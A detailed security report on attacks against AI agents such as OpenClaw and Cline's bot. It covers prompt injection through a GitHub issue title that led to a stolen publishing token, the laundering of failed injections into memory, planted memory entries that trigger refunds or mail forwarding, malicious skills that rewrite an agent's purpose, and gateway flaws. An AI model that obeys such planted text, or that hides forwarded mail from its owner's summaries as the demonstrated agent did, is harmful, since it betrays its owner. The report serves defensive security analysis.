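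Attackers may not need to practise on the victim's agent. OpenClaw's code is public, so they can install their own copy, connect it to a popular model and revise an email until the attack works on that copy. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses* includes a similar test, in which the attacker reuses web pages developed against a different agent. In its other adaptive tests, the attacker has up to ten rounds to study a defended agent's responses and improve the page.

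Developers have responded by letting the attacker adapt during training as well, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red. This should protect against a wider range of attacks than training on a fixed list would. But OpenAI also uses GPT-Red for its internal tests of indirect injection, and an attacker that uses different methods might succeed more often than the 0.21 per cent in the table. OpenAI checked for this problem with jailbreaks by testing Astra against attackers it had kept out of training, and Astra still improved on earlier models.

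Adaptive tests have biases too. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan used Shade on 85 recorded runs of coding and personal agents, some of them in OpenClaw. It put hostile text only in places an outsider could reach, then replayed each run from that point on the model under test. Shade had learned its methods by attacking Claude models, which makes comparisons between models uncertain, according to the report. An attack may fail on another model only because it is poorly suited to that model.

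### A thousand attempts

If each attempt independently has a 0.2 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is about 86 per cent (1 − 0.998^1000). The chance passes 50 per cent after about 350 attempts.

The measured results show that real attempts are not independent. If each attempt against Opus 5 had an independent 0.2 per cent chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed about 3 per cent of the time, but the measured figure was 2 per cent. The difference is much larger for Opus 4.5, against which a single attempt succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time. With independent attempts, that rate would imply about 38 per cent for ten attempts and 99 per cent for 100, but The Decoder gives the measured figures as 33.6 and 63 per cent.

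One reason is that some scenarios are much more vulnerable than others. Suppose attacks succeed a tenth of the time in one scenario out of 50 and never in the other 49. The average success rate is 0.2 per cent per attempt, but even 1,000 attempts per scenario would succeed in only 2 per cent of scenarios, because repeating a failed attack achieves little against a model that reliably recognises it.

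An attacker who learns from each failure, however, can make the next attempt more likely to succeed, so the risk may rise faster than in the simple calculation. But an owner who notices a series of strange emails may disconnect the mailbox and end the attempts.

An attacker can also send one email to 1,000 owners. If each agent has a 0.2 per cent chance of following the email's instructions, the attack will succeed on two agents on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. But if the owners all use the same model with similar settings, the successes will tend to cluster, so most versions of the email may fail on every agent while an occasional one works on many.

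## The Cline incident of February 2026

On 17 February 2026, an intruder published an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source coding agent. For about eight hours, anyone who installed Cline's command-line program from its usual source also got OpenClaw. The intruder used a publishing credential that Cline had tried and failed to cancel. Someone had probably stolen it weeks earlier through an attack that began with a prompt injection in a bug report that Cline's own AI bot read. Tests proved that an outsider could hijack the bot this way, but nobody has published proof that the thief did so.

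### From a bug report to the publishing credentials

Cline's developers keep their code on GitHub, where any user can open an "issue", a public post that reports a bug or asks for a feature. On 21 December 2025 they added a bot to respond to new issues. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 on GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's automated jobs on temporary computers. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account of the incident, confirms that anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the bot and that the model could run shell commands. The job copied each issue's title directly into the model's prompt.

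The security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness within days and tested it on a copy of the project. In *Clinejection* (2026), Khan describes wording an issue title as an error message that told the bot to install a helper tool before continuing, much like the fake prerequisites in the ClawHavoc campaign. According to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), the helper seemed to come from Cline because GitHub lets people reach code in a fork through the original project's address. The bot used npm, the standard tool and registry for JavaScript packages. npm runs a package's installation script automatically, so the model had no chance to inspect the code first.

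The model complied every time Khan tried, though he does not say how many attempts he made. Attacks on the same model succeeded only 0.5 per cent of the time in the contest that OpenClaw's documentation cites, but that figure is an average over many kinds of attack. Khan asked for something that coding assistants routinely do, and he could practise on a copy until the wording worked.

An attacker who controlled the bot's computer still did not have the publishing credentials. The bot could read the project's code and write on issues, and the only secret it could reach directly was the key Cline used to pay for Claude. To get further, an attacker had to go through the cache, where GitHub Actions stores downloaded packages so later jobs can reuse them. Jobs on a project's main branch share one cache, even if some never use it. Every night, one of Cline's jobs loaded packages from this cache,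 then built and published a test version of Cline.

An attacker could make GitHub discard the existing cache entries, which could not be overwritten, by adding more than 10 GB of junk. Since November 2025 GitHub had discarded the excess immediately instead of once a day, which made the attack much faster. The attacker could then store altered packages under the names the nightly job would look for. At about 2 a.m. UTC that job would load them and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing credentials. Khan had already released a tool, Cacheract, that automates these steps.

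The nightly credentials also worked for Cline's main releases, because the two marketplaces for its editor extension tie a credential to the publisher rather than to one product, and on npm Cline used a single package for both kinds of release. The extension had more than five million installations, many of which updated automatically.

### A late fix and the wrong token

Khan reported the weakness on 1 January through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He tried again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, but received only an automatic ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes.

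Cline also began to replace its credentials. It replaced those for the extension marketplaces, but on npm its staff deleted the wrong token. They checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one. The next day Khan received an anonymous email whose sender claimed to have working Cline credentials. He passed the claim on to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked every old token.

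At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving npm token to publish version 2.3.0. Cline released a clean version, 2.4.0, at 11:23 and deprecated 2.3.0 at 11:30. It also revoked the right token.

### How firmly the evidence ties the injection to the theft

The bot had been gone for eight days when version 2.3.0 appeared, so if an injection exposed the token, it must have happened while the bot was still running. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, searched public archives of GitHub activity with an AI tool and found an attempt. On 28 January, twelve days before Khan went public, an account with a name resembling GitHub's own automation opened an issue on the real Cline project. The issue's title contained an instruction for the bot to install a package from the account's copy of Cline. About five minutes later, the account closed the issue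 and changed the title to "user error". The wording of the original title closely followed Khan's tests, which anyone could have read in his public test copy.

From 31 January to 3 February, Cline's nightly job failed in an unusual way that matches a known fault in Cacheract. Khan noticed this before he published. The anonymous email of 10 February fits too, because its sender correctly said that the npm credential still worked.

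The public evidence is incomplete, however. Nobody has published a log that shows the bot following the instructions in the January title or the nightly job sending out the token. Bargury writes that he could not recover the script the package would have fetched, which the attacker had deleted, but a list at the end of his report marks it as recovered. He still attributes both the theft and the release to that account with high confidence. The account's owner, the author of the email and the publisher of 2.3.0 may be the same person or different people.

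Cline's account leaves the same gap. Rizwan explains what an attacker could have done with the bot and later calls the token "exposed", but never says how anyone got it. Khan at first called the entry route unclear, though the bot was the most obvious candidate. In a later statement to readers, which Briefly's *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw* reproduces from The Register, he denies testing on Cline's own project and asserts that someone else found his demonstration and used it to obtain the credentials. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* uses the phrase "reportedly exploited", while The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* presents the theft by injection as fact.

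The theft still most likely began with the injection. The timing fits, and none of these accounts proposes another route. But an injection alone would only have let the attacker run code on a computer that did not hold the publishing credentials. The attacker also needed the shared cache to reach them, and the npm token was still usable on 17 February only because Cline had deleted the wrong token.

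The Hacker News (2026) reported that the intruder's identity and aims were unknown. Bargury believes the attack was a demonstration, because the payload was harmless and because the same account had just been probing a project that the software company New Relic had opened to bug hunters.

### What version 2.3.0 did

The intruder changed the version number and added one instruction that made npm install the latest OpenClaw after installing Cline. The Cline program itself was byte-for-byte identical to the previous release.

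The registry recorded about 4,000 downloads, according to *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), a report by the security company StepSecurity. That is roughly normal traffic. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) gives 418,545 downloads for the month up to the incident, an average of about 4,650 every eight hours. Some downloads go to automated build systems or to companies that scan new packages, so probably fewer than 4,000 people were affected. However, The Hacker News reports that Microsoft saw a small but noticeable rise in OpenClaw installations.

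The only known harm is the unwanted installation. Cline checked every release since 21 December and found no others that were unauthorised. Rizwan also states that nobody accessed user data. Cline cannot inspect its users' computers, but nothing in the release would have collected their data.

StepSecurity and Endor Labs, where Plate works, disagree about how exposed those users were. Likhith calls OpenClaw a persistent backdoor because its gateway runs in the background and survives a restart. Plate points out that the release neither installed the gateway as a background service nor started it. The single added instruction only installed the package, which supports Plate's point. Likhith's warning applies to machines where someone went on to set up OpenClaw. Likhith also mentions a serious flaw in OpenClaw versions from before 29 January, but the release fetched the latest version, which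 should have included the fix.

GitHub's advisory rates the incident's severity as low. Bargury objects that such a breach is as serious as any. The rating is fair for what version 2.3.0 did, but the same token would have let the intruder publish a password stealer under Cline's name. Attackers published a credential stealer under another project's name in September. SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer* describes three hijacked releases of a memory plugin for OpenClaw, with malware that ran whenever the gateway started and each time the agent recalled a memory.

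### A legitimate agent installed without consent

People who choose OpenClaw decide which accounts to link and which commands to allow, but Cline's users made no such decisions. Someone who does not know that an agent is on their computer will not update or restrict it. An outsider who can send that agent instructions can use it to access files and run commands remotely. Snyk quotes the security researcher Yuval Zacharia on what it means if an attacker can do this: "The agent is the implant, and plain text is the protocol." (An implant is a hidden program that carries out an attacker's orders.) There is no sign that anyone could send the agent instructions remotely in this incident.

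Attackers have used legitimate agents against their owners before. In August 2025, malicious versions of Nx, a software build tool, ran coding agents that developers had already installed, including Claude Code and Gemini CLI, with permission checks switched off, and used them to find and send out secrets. An attacker who installs an agent first would not need the victim to have one. But anyone who can run an installation script on a computer can also steal its files directly, so the main advantage of using an agent is that it attracts less suspicion.

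Malware scanners look for known malicious files and suspicious behaviour. OpenClaw's files are public, many developers install them on purpose, and it normally runs commands and reads files. Blocking it would annoy those developers, but a scanner that allows it cannot detect when it was installed without the owner asking for it. grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* makes the same point about npm's built-in security check, which had no malware to find.

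The case fits awkwardly into the usual categories of public vulnerability records. The advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), names no type of weakness and describes OpenClaw as legitimate. A second record, OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), lists Cline 2.3.0 as malicious, but the earliest of its three sources entered the database on 12 March, 23 days after the release. GitHub's own malware entry followed in September. A scanner that relied on these sources would not have helped during the critical eight hours.

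StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release after 14 minutes by comparing it with earlier ones. Cline normally published through GitHub's automation, which attaches a signed record of where a package was built. Version 2.3.0 came from an ordinary user account, lacked that record, and contained a new installation script. Endor Labs's software detected the same changes. Both systems could flag the release as abnormal for Cline without determining whether OpenClaw was dangerous.

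### The fixes and the permission that mattered most

Cline no longer uses the shared cache in any job that handles publishing credentials. It now publishes to npm with short-lived credentials that GitHub's automation obtains for each run. Plate explains that Cline had adopted this method before the incident but had left the older, long-lived tokens valid. Staff who cancel a credential must now test that it has stopped working. Cline also promised a formal process, with deadlines, for handling security reports, and hired outside firms to audit its publishing system.

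The change to short-lived credentials would have stopped the release of 17 February, which depended on a stolen token, and according to grith this change alone would have prevented the attack. But an attacker whose code was already running inside the publishing job could probably have used that job's short-lived credentials, and the release might then have carried a valid record of origin. The change to the cache protects against this kind of attack.

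Shell access was the only one of the bot's permissions whose removal would have stopped the attack at the start. Without it, the issue title might still have misled the model, but the model could not have installed the package. To sort bug reports, the bot needed only to read the code and post replies. Rizwan concedes that giving a shell to a model that reads strangers' text amounts to giving one to every GitHub user, and Cline has ruled out shell access for any future bot. Khan recommends also removing the tools for writing and editing files.

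Limiting who could trigger the bot would also have kept this attacker out, but the bot would then have ignored most of the people whose reports it was meant to handle. Such a limit is also less secure than it looks. The Next Web describes a flaw, reported in June, in the Anthropic software that Cline's bot was built on. An attacker could edit a trusted user's issue after the job had started but before Claude read it, so Claude received the attacker's text as trusted input. Such text could still mislead a bot without a shell into posting a false reply, or might make it leak something it had read if it had web access, but the attacker could not have used that bot to tamper with Cline's releases.

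## Poisoned memory and altered agent files

Cline's bot handled each bug report in a separate job on a temporary computer, but a personal agent keeps notes from one task to the next. An attacker who gets a sentence into those notes can influence later tasks unrelated to the original message. In one demonstration, an agent recognised hostile emails and refused to obey them, but copied parts of them into its notes. It later treated similar notes as facts about its owner and sent the attacker a copy of every new email the owner received.

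### What the agent reads when a session starts

OpenClaw's *Agent runtime* lists eight files that OpenClaw copies into the system prompt when a session begins. AGENTS.md is for instructions, SOUL.md for the persona, USER.md for the owner's profile, MEMORY.md for long-term memory, IDENTITY.md for the agent's name and style, TOOLS.md for notes about tools, and HEARTBEAT.md for the periodic checks. BOOTSTRAP.md guides only the first run, after which the agent deletes it.

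The agent can edit these files, which is how it learns its owner's habits. It also writes daily notes, and OpenClaw prompts it to save important context before shortening a long conversation. A background process called "dreaming" can later move material from the notes into MEMORY.md. One page of the documentation lists dreaming as on by default and another lists it as off, so owners have to check their own settings.

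Unlike web pages, the start-up files reach the model without being marked as untrusted. They are part of the system prompt, which developers train models to give the most authority. The files' wording adds to that authority. The January template of OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* (2026) describes SOUL.md to the agent as "who you are" and the agent's notes as its "continuity".

In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when these files contain false information. They connected OpenClaw to Gmail, local files and a test account on the payment service Stripe, and tried to make it do harm in 12 scenarios. In one, they planted a record that the owner regularly refunded customers, then asked for the usual refunds. The agent, which asked for confirmation when there was no such record, issued them all without asking.

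The table shows the share of runs in which the agent took the harmful action without checking with its owner. The false information was either already in MEMORY.md or came from earlier in the same conversation.

| Model | Nothing planted | Planted in MEMORY.md | Planted in the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 98.3% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 100.0% | 76.7% |
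| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 85.0% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 80.0% | 40.0% |

All four models acted on a false memory at least as often as on a false statement in the conversation, although for GPT-5.4 the difference was one run in 60. The planted texts may not have matched word for word, so the comparison is only suggestive.

In a separate step, Wang and colleagues asked the agents to write the false information into MEMORY.md themselves, and the agents did so in 75 to 100 per cent of attempts. These requests came over Telegram, as an owner's would, so the result shows that agents rarely question what their owner seems to want them to remember, but not that a stranger could plant the same information by email.

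### Prompt laundering

In *Pwning OpenClaw and Other Agents with Prompt Laundering*, published in August 2026, Patrick Walsh of the security company IronCore Labs describes a way he found to do it by email. In early April he set up OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and an hourly job that read a Yahoo mailbox and sent the owner a summary over Telegram. Walsh played both the attacker and the owner.

He first tried to make the agent forward private mail directly. He used fake system messages, encoded text, foreign languages and instructions in verse, but none worked. The agent often warned the owner that the messages looked like injection attempts.

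The agent's daily notes, however, kept parts of the failed attacks. Some entries were to-do items about moving work email to the attacker's address, and another recorded a made-up company policy against using Yahoo for business. The notes left out both the agent's warnings and OpenClaw's markers for untrusted text. Walsh calls this "prompt laundering" because text from a stranger ends up looking like the agent's own record.

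The hourly job did not load the daily notes, so Walsh still had to get his text into MEMORY.md. The January template instructed the agent to read that file only in direct chats with its owner, but by April OpenClaw loaded it into scheduled jobs as well. Over several days, Walsh sent emails claiming that the attacker's address was the owner's other account. He called it "internal" because OpenClaw's instructions for scheduled jobs prohibit sending messages directly to external recipients. After the third of these emails, the job wrote the claim into that day's notes, MEMORY.md and USER.md. It did not wait for dreaming, so turning dreaming off would not have helped.

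From then on, the attacker could give orders by email. The first orders failed, so Walsh read the agent's logs to find out why, then sent more detailed instructions. The agent changed the script that fetched the mail to forward new messages to the attacker. It also changed its own instructions for the summaries to leave out the attacker's emails, and the owner received no sign that anything had happened.

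This is a security company's demonstration of its own attack, on one agent with one model. Walsh does not report the number of trials or a success rate. He says only that he rarely needed more than four emails to establish a fact if he spaced them out. A real attacker could not have read the victim's logs, but could have practised on their own copy of OpenClaw. Walsh expects the attack to work on other agents that save memories automatically, including ChatGPT and Claude, but he has not tested it on them.

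Even so, the demonstration reveals a gap in the usual tests of prompt injection. Walsh cites OpenAI's figure that GPT-5.4 resists 99.8 per cent of injections. A test that ends when the agent refuses would count all his early emails as failed attacks, even though some had already changed the agent's notes.

The hourly summaries gave the owner a chance to notice. When Walsh read them as the owner, he deleted the suspicious emails and thought he had dealt with the problem, but the notes remained. An agent that reads a company's mail, documents and call transcripts without reporting on each one would give its owner even less warning.

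### Memories that load and memories the agent must find

MEMORY.md and USER.md load in every session, so an attacker who plants a false entry there does not have to guess what the owner will ask. In *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a fake policy rule in memory made the agent refuse harmless requests in later sessions. An owner could easily mistake these refusals for a fault in the model.

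An older daily note affects the agent only if a search retrieves it, so the attacker must predict the subject of the search and word the note to match. Attacks on searchable document collections, such as PoisonedRAG, face the same constraint. However, a poisoned daily note is harder for the owner to find than one in MEMORY.md, because it may be among months of other notes, while MEMORY.md is a single file meant to stay short.

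A poisoned note can also move from one group to the other. Dreaming may promote it to MEMORY.md, or the agent may copy it there while doing something else, as in Walsh's test.

The person who exploits a poisoned memory may have few access rights. In a lab demonstration by the security company Lakera, a Discord channel member who lacked administrator rights triggered the final attack, but the agent had those rights on the test machine.

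### Misleading guidance from a skill

A skill can add text to the agent's start-up context without changing any of the owner's files. OpenClaw lets skills register hooks, code that runs at set moments, and one type of hook runs before the owner's first message. In *Trojan's Whisper*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) found 134 popular skills on ClawHub that use hooks for legitimate purposes. The highest-rated had 221,000 downloads.

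The researchers wrote 26 malicious skills that used this hook to give the agent bad advice instead of direct orders. In one, they described a project's version history folders as temporary files. When the user later asked the agent to free disk space, it deleted those folders.

They tested the skills on six models in a copy of a fictional developer's home directory containing fake passwords and keys. Each model received two deliberately vague requests per skill, for a total of 312 runs. The abstract gives success rates of 16.0 to 64.2 per cent, but the introduction gives rates of up to 89 per cent and a number of requests too large to fit the 312 runs. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the most vulnerable model, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the most resistant.

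These rates combine different outcomes. Ten of the skills succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action, such as collecting passwords. Another eight only had to make it give unsafe advice, and the last eight only had to get an advertisement or other promotion into its reply. The researchers tested only one model, DeepSeek-V3, without the bad advice. Its rate in the persistence category was already 0.5, which would be half the runs on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the harm in that category may therefore be the model's normal behaviour.

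Scanners detected almost none of the malicious skills. A rule-based scanner and a classifier that used Claude each flagged one of the 26, and LLM Guard flagged none. SkillScan, a commercial service, gave the most dangerous group an average risk score of about 20 out of 100, but gave 100 to a legitimate skill that modifies the system. Liu and colleagues had revised each malicious skill until a language model acting as a security reviewer accepted it, so they had selected for skills that were hard to detect, as an attacker could also do.

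### Two real skills that changed the agent

Attackers have published skills that alter the agent itself, though these are rare. In early February, VirusTotal (2026) listed "cognitive rootkits" among the techniques it was already seeing in OpenClaw skills. Guo and colleagues describe two clear examples from the skills they recovered for *MalSkillBench*.

The first, project-init, targets Anthropic's Claude Code rather than OpenClaw. Its setup script adds a start-up hook to Claude Code's settings file. Every new session then downloads and runs code from the attacker, even if the user never uses the skill again. The attacker can change that code at any time.

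The second, moltbookagent, tells the agent that it is an independent being that should expand and evolve. A helper script replaces the purpose stated in the agent's prompt with serving a particular person and advancing that person's project. It also adds the goals of collecting other agents' system prompts and spreading the project to those agents. Guo and colleagues found the same approach in another skill, publish-dist. They do not report whether any user's agent adopted the new purpose.

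### What the remedies cost

Walsh's attack depended on notes that did not record where their contents came from. If OpenClaw tracked the source of each memory, it could keep treating a stranger's claim as untrusted. OpenClaw's documentation describes such a record, but the record keeps only the latest tracked change to a file, so it may point to a later session than the one that caused the problem. Walsh recommends that summaries of untrusted text also count as untrusted. Keeping all such text out of memory would be safer, but the agent would then lose access to most of what it had read in emails and documents.

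A label also does little if the model can ignore it. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* proposes a check outside the model, in which the owner approves one exact action and an attacker cannot reuse that approval for another. The prototype covers five of ten planned checkpoints, and the other five remain untested.

Owners could instead approve each change to memory. Wang and colleagues told their agents to wait for approval before editing memory or identity files. The share of malicious changes that went through fell from 87 to 5 per cent, but the share of legitimate ones also fell, from 100 to about 6 per cent. The researchers conclude that the agents could not distinguish malicious changes from legitimate ones.

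That conclusion may be too pessimistic. The legitimate and malicious requests had the same structure, so the agents had little basis for telling them apart. The researchers also counted a change only if the agent had edited the file, so an update still waiting for approval would have looked like a blocked one. With an owner available to answer, the agent could still learn, but it would interrupt the owner often. Approval would work well against Walsh's attack, because only the owner knows whether an email address is theirs. But an owner who has to approve dozens of notes a day may soon stop reading them.

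Starting a new conversation does not remove poisoned memory, because the memory files stay in place. OpenClaw's basic reset command automatically loads the notes from that day and the day before. Deleting the memory files removes the poisoned entries, but also everything useful the agent has learned. Walsh suggests version control, which records each change and lets the owner restore an earlier copy. However, the owner has to work out when the poisoning began, and may lose legitimate memories from after that date.

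AGENTS.md and SOUL.md seldom need to change, so making these start-up files read-only causes little inconvenience. If MEMORY.md and USER.md are read-only too, the owner has to update them by hand. An agent that has a command line and runs under the owner's account can often make a file writable again, so the restriction has to prevent this too. Read-only files would not stop the skills in *Trojan's Whisper*, which don't change those files. Liu and colleagues suggest that marketplaces review every skill that uses a start-up hook, and that the model receive only structured facts about a skill, such as the names of its tools. Limiting the model to structured facts would remove the attack, but also the written advice that makes skills useful and easy to create.

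Another option is to check the agent's actions instead of its memories. Wang and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a checklist to go through before acting, with questions such as whether the action could be undone. Attacks through poisoned memory then succeeded 17.5 per cent of the time, down from 89.2 per cent. Malicious skills still succeeded 63.8 per cent of the time, because their scripts can do harm without the model reviewing each step. The checklist had little effect unless the agent loaded it at the start of the session.

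### Why deleting a skill may not end the attack

Deleting a skill removes its own files, which is sometimes enough. Once deleted, a skill that supplied bad advice through a start-up hook should no longer influence new sessions, unless the agent has copied the advice into its memory. But project-init's hook is in Claude Code's settings, so it keeps running after the user deletes the skill. A rewritten purpose can also survive deletion, and so did the scheduled jobs that some ClawHavoc skills created. The owner therefore has to check the start-up files, hooks, scheduled jobs and any scripts the agent can edit.

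Walsh's attack did not use a skill, and it affected several files. If the owner had repaired only the altered script, which forwarded mail, the false claim in MEMORY.md and USER.md would have left the agent ready to obey the attacker's next email. Removing the claim from those two files would not have stopped the script, and the agent could have copied the claim back into memory from the daily notes or session transcripts. OpenClaw stores the transcripts outside the workspace, so they would have remained even if the owner had deleted the whole workspace.

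## OpenClaw's own software flaws and its isolation from the computer

Most of the attacks described so far worked by misleading the agent or its owner, but attackers could exploit one flaw in OpenClaw's own code without misleading either. According to Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026), if the owner visited a malicious web page while OpenClaw was running, the page could guess the gateway's password and take over the agent. OpenClaw's developers fixed this within a day, but researchers have reported hundreds of other flaws. Some could have let an attacker who tricked the agent into a single tool call take control of the whole computer. Isolating the agent limits such damage, but much less once the owner connects an email account.

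### How a web page reached a local service

By default, OpenClaw's gateway accepts connections only from its own computer, through an address called localhost. This blocks other computers but not web pages opened on that computer, because a page's code runs in the browser and its connections to localhost therefore come from the same computer.

Browsers usually stop a page from reading data that belongs to other sites, but they don't apply this rule to WebSockets, the long-lived two-way connections that the gateway uses. The browser's request identifies the site opening the connection, and the service on the other end has to accept or reject the connection. OpenClaw's developers had assumed that any local connection came from the owner's software.

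The page still had to log in. Owners protect the gateway with a password or a token (a long random string). The gateway limited wrong guesses, but it exempted local connections from the limit and did not log their failures. In Oasis's lab, a web page made hundreds of guesses a second, enough to try a list of common passwords in under a second and a large dictionary in minutes. After a correct guess, the gateway registered the page as a trusted device without asking the owner, again because the connection was local. The attacker could then give the agent orders, read its settings and logs, and run commands on connected devices.

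Oasis, which sells access controls for AI agents, writes that any website could take over an agent this way, but its demonstration depended on a guessable password. Hundreds of guesses a second would not be enough to find a long random token. Oasis reports no attack outside its lab. A real attack would have been hard to detect afterwards because the gateway didn't log failed guesses.

The developers rated the flaw, which The Hacker News calls ClawJacked, as high severity and fixed it in version 2026.2.25. DeepSeaX's *ClawJacked* dates that version to 26 February, the day Oasis published its report. Anyone who did not update at once was therefore running software with a publicly described flaw.

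An earlier flaw, CVE-2026-25253, let an attacker steal even a random token. The security company Adversa AI explains that OpenClaw's browser control panel accepted a gateway address from a link and sent its stored token there. If an owner opened an attacker's link, the attacker received the token and could use it through the owner's browser to switch off sandboxing and run commands.

Some gateways can also be reached directly from the internet. The United Nations University puts the number of exposed OpenClaw installations in early 2026 at 135,000. An exposed gateway may still require a token, so attackers could not necessarily control all of these agents. But whenever researchers published a new gateway flaw, attackers could try it on these installations without luring the owner to a web page.

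Running OpenClaw in a container, which separates it from the rest of the computer, can make exposure to the network more likely. OpenClaw's *Security* (October 2026 version) explains that a normal installation listens only locally, while the project's ready-made container images accept outside connections by default and require authentication. A program in a container has its own localhost, which the rest of the computer cannot reach, so it has to accept connections from outside the container to be usable. An owner who chose a container for safety may then open the gateway to the network by mistake.

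### What researchers and users reported

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts 470 security advisories about OpenClaw, which are notices that describe a flaw and usually its fix. The advisories date from 31 January to 15 April, an average of more than six a day.

| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 121 | 25.7% |
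| Incoming messages from chat services | 119 | 25.3% |
| Rules about which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tools | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container sandbox | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text in the model's context | 11 | 2.3% |
| Other | 6 | 1.3% |

The gateway had the most flaws and the most serious ones, with 7 rated critical and 47 rated high. Many of the chat flaws came from treating a person's name as proof of their identity. An owner can give OpenClaw a list of approved people and have it accept messages only from them. On the chat service Nextcloud Talk, OpenClaw accepted a sender if either their permanent ID or their display name matched the list. Any user can change their display name, so a stranger who took an approved person's name could give the agent orders.

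On Telegram, OpenClaw identified approved users by username, which one person can give up and another can claim. The project's automated tests checked that approval by username worked, because the developers considered it a feature. Suwansathit and colleagues found the same mistake in 13 of the 35 chat advisories they had collected by February. They attribute it to developers writing a separate check for each chat service. OpenClaw now uses permanent IDs for both services, and a repair tool converts old Telegram usernames in an owner's settings.

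The command rules could fail because they checked a command's text, which the computer sometimes interprets differently. Some utilities contain many smaller programs, so an owner who approved such a utility for a single purpose could unknowingly approve almost any command. Forbidden options also got through when abbreviated. OpenClaw fixed both problems in February, along with a third that involved commands split across lines.

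Only 11 advisories concerned text that reached the model's context, but OpenClaw does not treat most successful injections as vulnerabilities, so this count does not show how common prompt injection is. The totals also depend on how many researchers examine the code. As more did, the number of advisories rose from 190 in the February count to 470 by mid-April.

Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,*, studied what users and developers reported in public. They began with more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026 and 358 GitHub issues with a security label, and kept 162 posts and 180 issues that described a concrete problem. They matched these to a standard catalogue of software weaknesses and found 521 instances of 59 types.

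Access problems made up 35.3 per cent of the instances. They included gateways open to strangers and agents with more permissions than their tasks required. One user complained that OpenClaw had sent Discord and Instagram messages without permission. Exposure of private data came next (18.4 per cent), followed by injection (16.7 per cent) and unsafe execution, such as running code from untrusted skills (11.7 per cent). The injection figure includes ordinary failures to check input, so it does not measure prompt injection alone.

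The researchers did not test whether anyone could exploit the 521 instances, so the total is not a count of confirmed vulnerabilities. One report can also count as several instances. Reddit posts averaged two each and GitHub issues about one, so Reddit supplied 63 per cent of the total from fewer reports than GitHub. Some posts probably repeat news stories, and every further post about the same story could add to the total. One post mentions more than 900 exposed gateways, which its author is unlikely to have counted.

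The sample leaves out attacks that nobody noticed, flaws that researchers reported privately, and most use inside companies. It may also leave out some relevant Reddit posts, because the researchers used two language models to filter them. The researchers checked 500 of the roughly 24,000 posts the models rejected and found none that belonged in the study, but the models could still have wrongly rejected a hundred or so.

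The advisories are better evidence of mistakes in OpenClaw's code, while the Reddit posts are better evidence of mistakes in how people set it up. Neither source shows how often attackers exploited these mistakes.

### One missing check after an injection

An injected instruction can make the model request a harmful action, but OpenClaw's code still has to carry it out, and a permission check at that point can stop the attack. If injections succeed on 0.5 per cent of attempts and a separate check blocks 99 of every 100 harmful actions, only 0.005 per cent of attempts do harm. A flaw that lets the attacker bypass the check would raise that rate a hundredfold, even if injections succeeded no more often.

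Suwansathit and colleagues describe how such flaws could combine. One of OpenClaw's tools let the model choose which gateway address to connect to, and OpenClaw sent its access token with each connection. To steal the token, an attacker only had to use a web page to get the model to enter the attacker's address. A model trained to refuse obvious theft might have complied, because a request to enter an address looks much less alarming than a request to send someone a password.

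With the token, the attacker could connect to the real gateway as an operator. The gateway also let operators rewrite the list of commands a connected computer would run without approval. The attacker could add a program to that list and have the agent run it with the owner's permissions. No single advisory described the whole attack, and developers who ranked the flaws one by one could have underestimated the danger.

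The researchers reconstructed this chain from the code changes that fixed it, and they do not report testing it from start to finish. On a default installation, the attacker would also have needed a way to reach the local gateway, such as the owner's browser. OpenClaw now lets its tools connect only to the local gateway or one the owner has configured, and it blocks changes to the approval list by this route. Blocking those changes alone would have broken the chain, although an attacker with the token could still have given the agent orders.

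Another flaw let an injection spread between agents. Agents in one OpenClaw installation can send each other messages, and OpenClaw used to store these as if the user had typed them. An agent that had read a hostile email could therefore pass the attacker's instruction to a second agent, which would treat it as the user's. OpenClaw now labels these messages and leaves them out when it builds memories from a conversation. The model may still ignore the label, but it cannot change what the memory code leaves out.

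OpenClaw also passed its sandbox settings to Docker, the program that runs the containers, without checking them. A malicious plugin could change those settings to give a container access to Docker's own controls, and an attacker could then start another container with access to the whole disk. The fix added nearly 700 lines of code, mostly to reject dangerous settings, which shows how much the sandbox had relied on Docker's defaults for protection.

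### What isolation contains and what email leaves open

Isolation limits what an agent can reach after it follows instructions in a hostile email, but it does not make the model less likely to follow them. OpenClaw users often recommend isolation to each other. Akhond and colleagues extracted 543 pieces of security advice from Reddit comments; 27 per cent concerned limits on access and 17 per cent concerned isolated environments.

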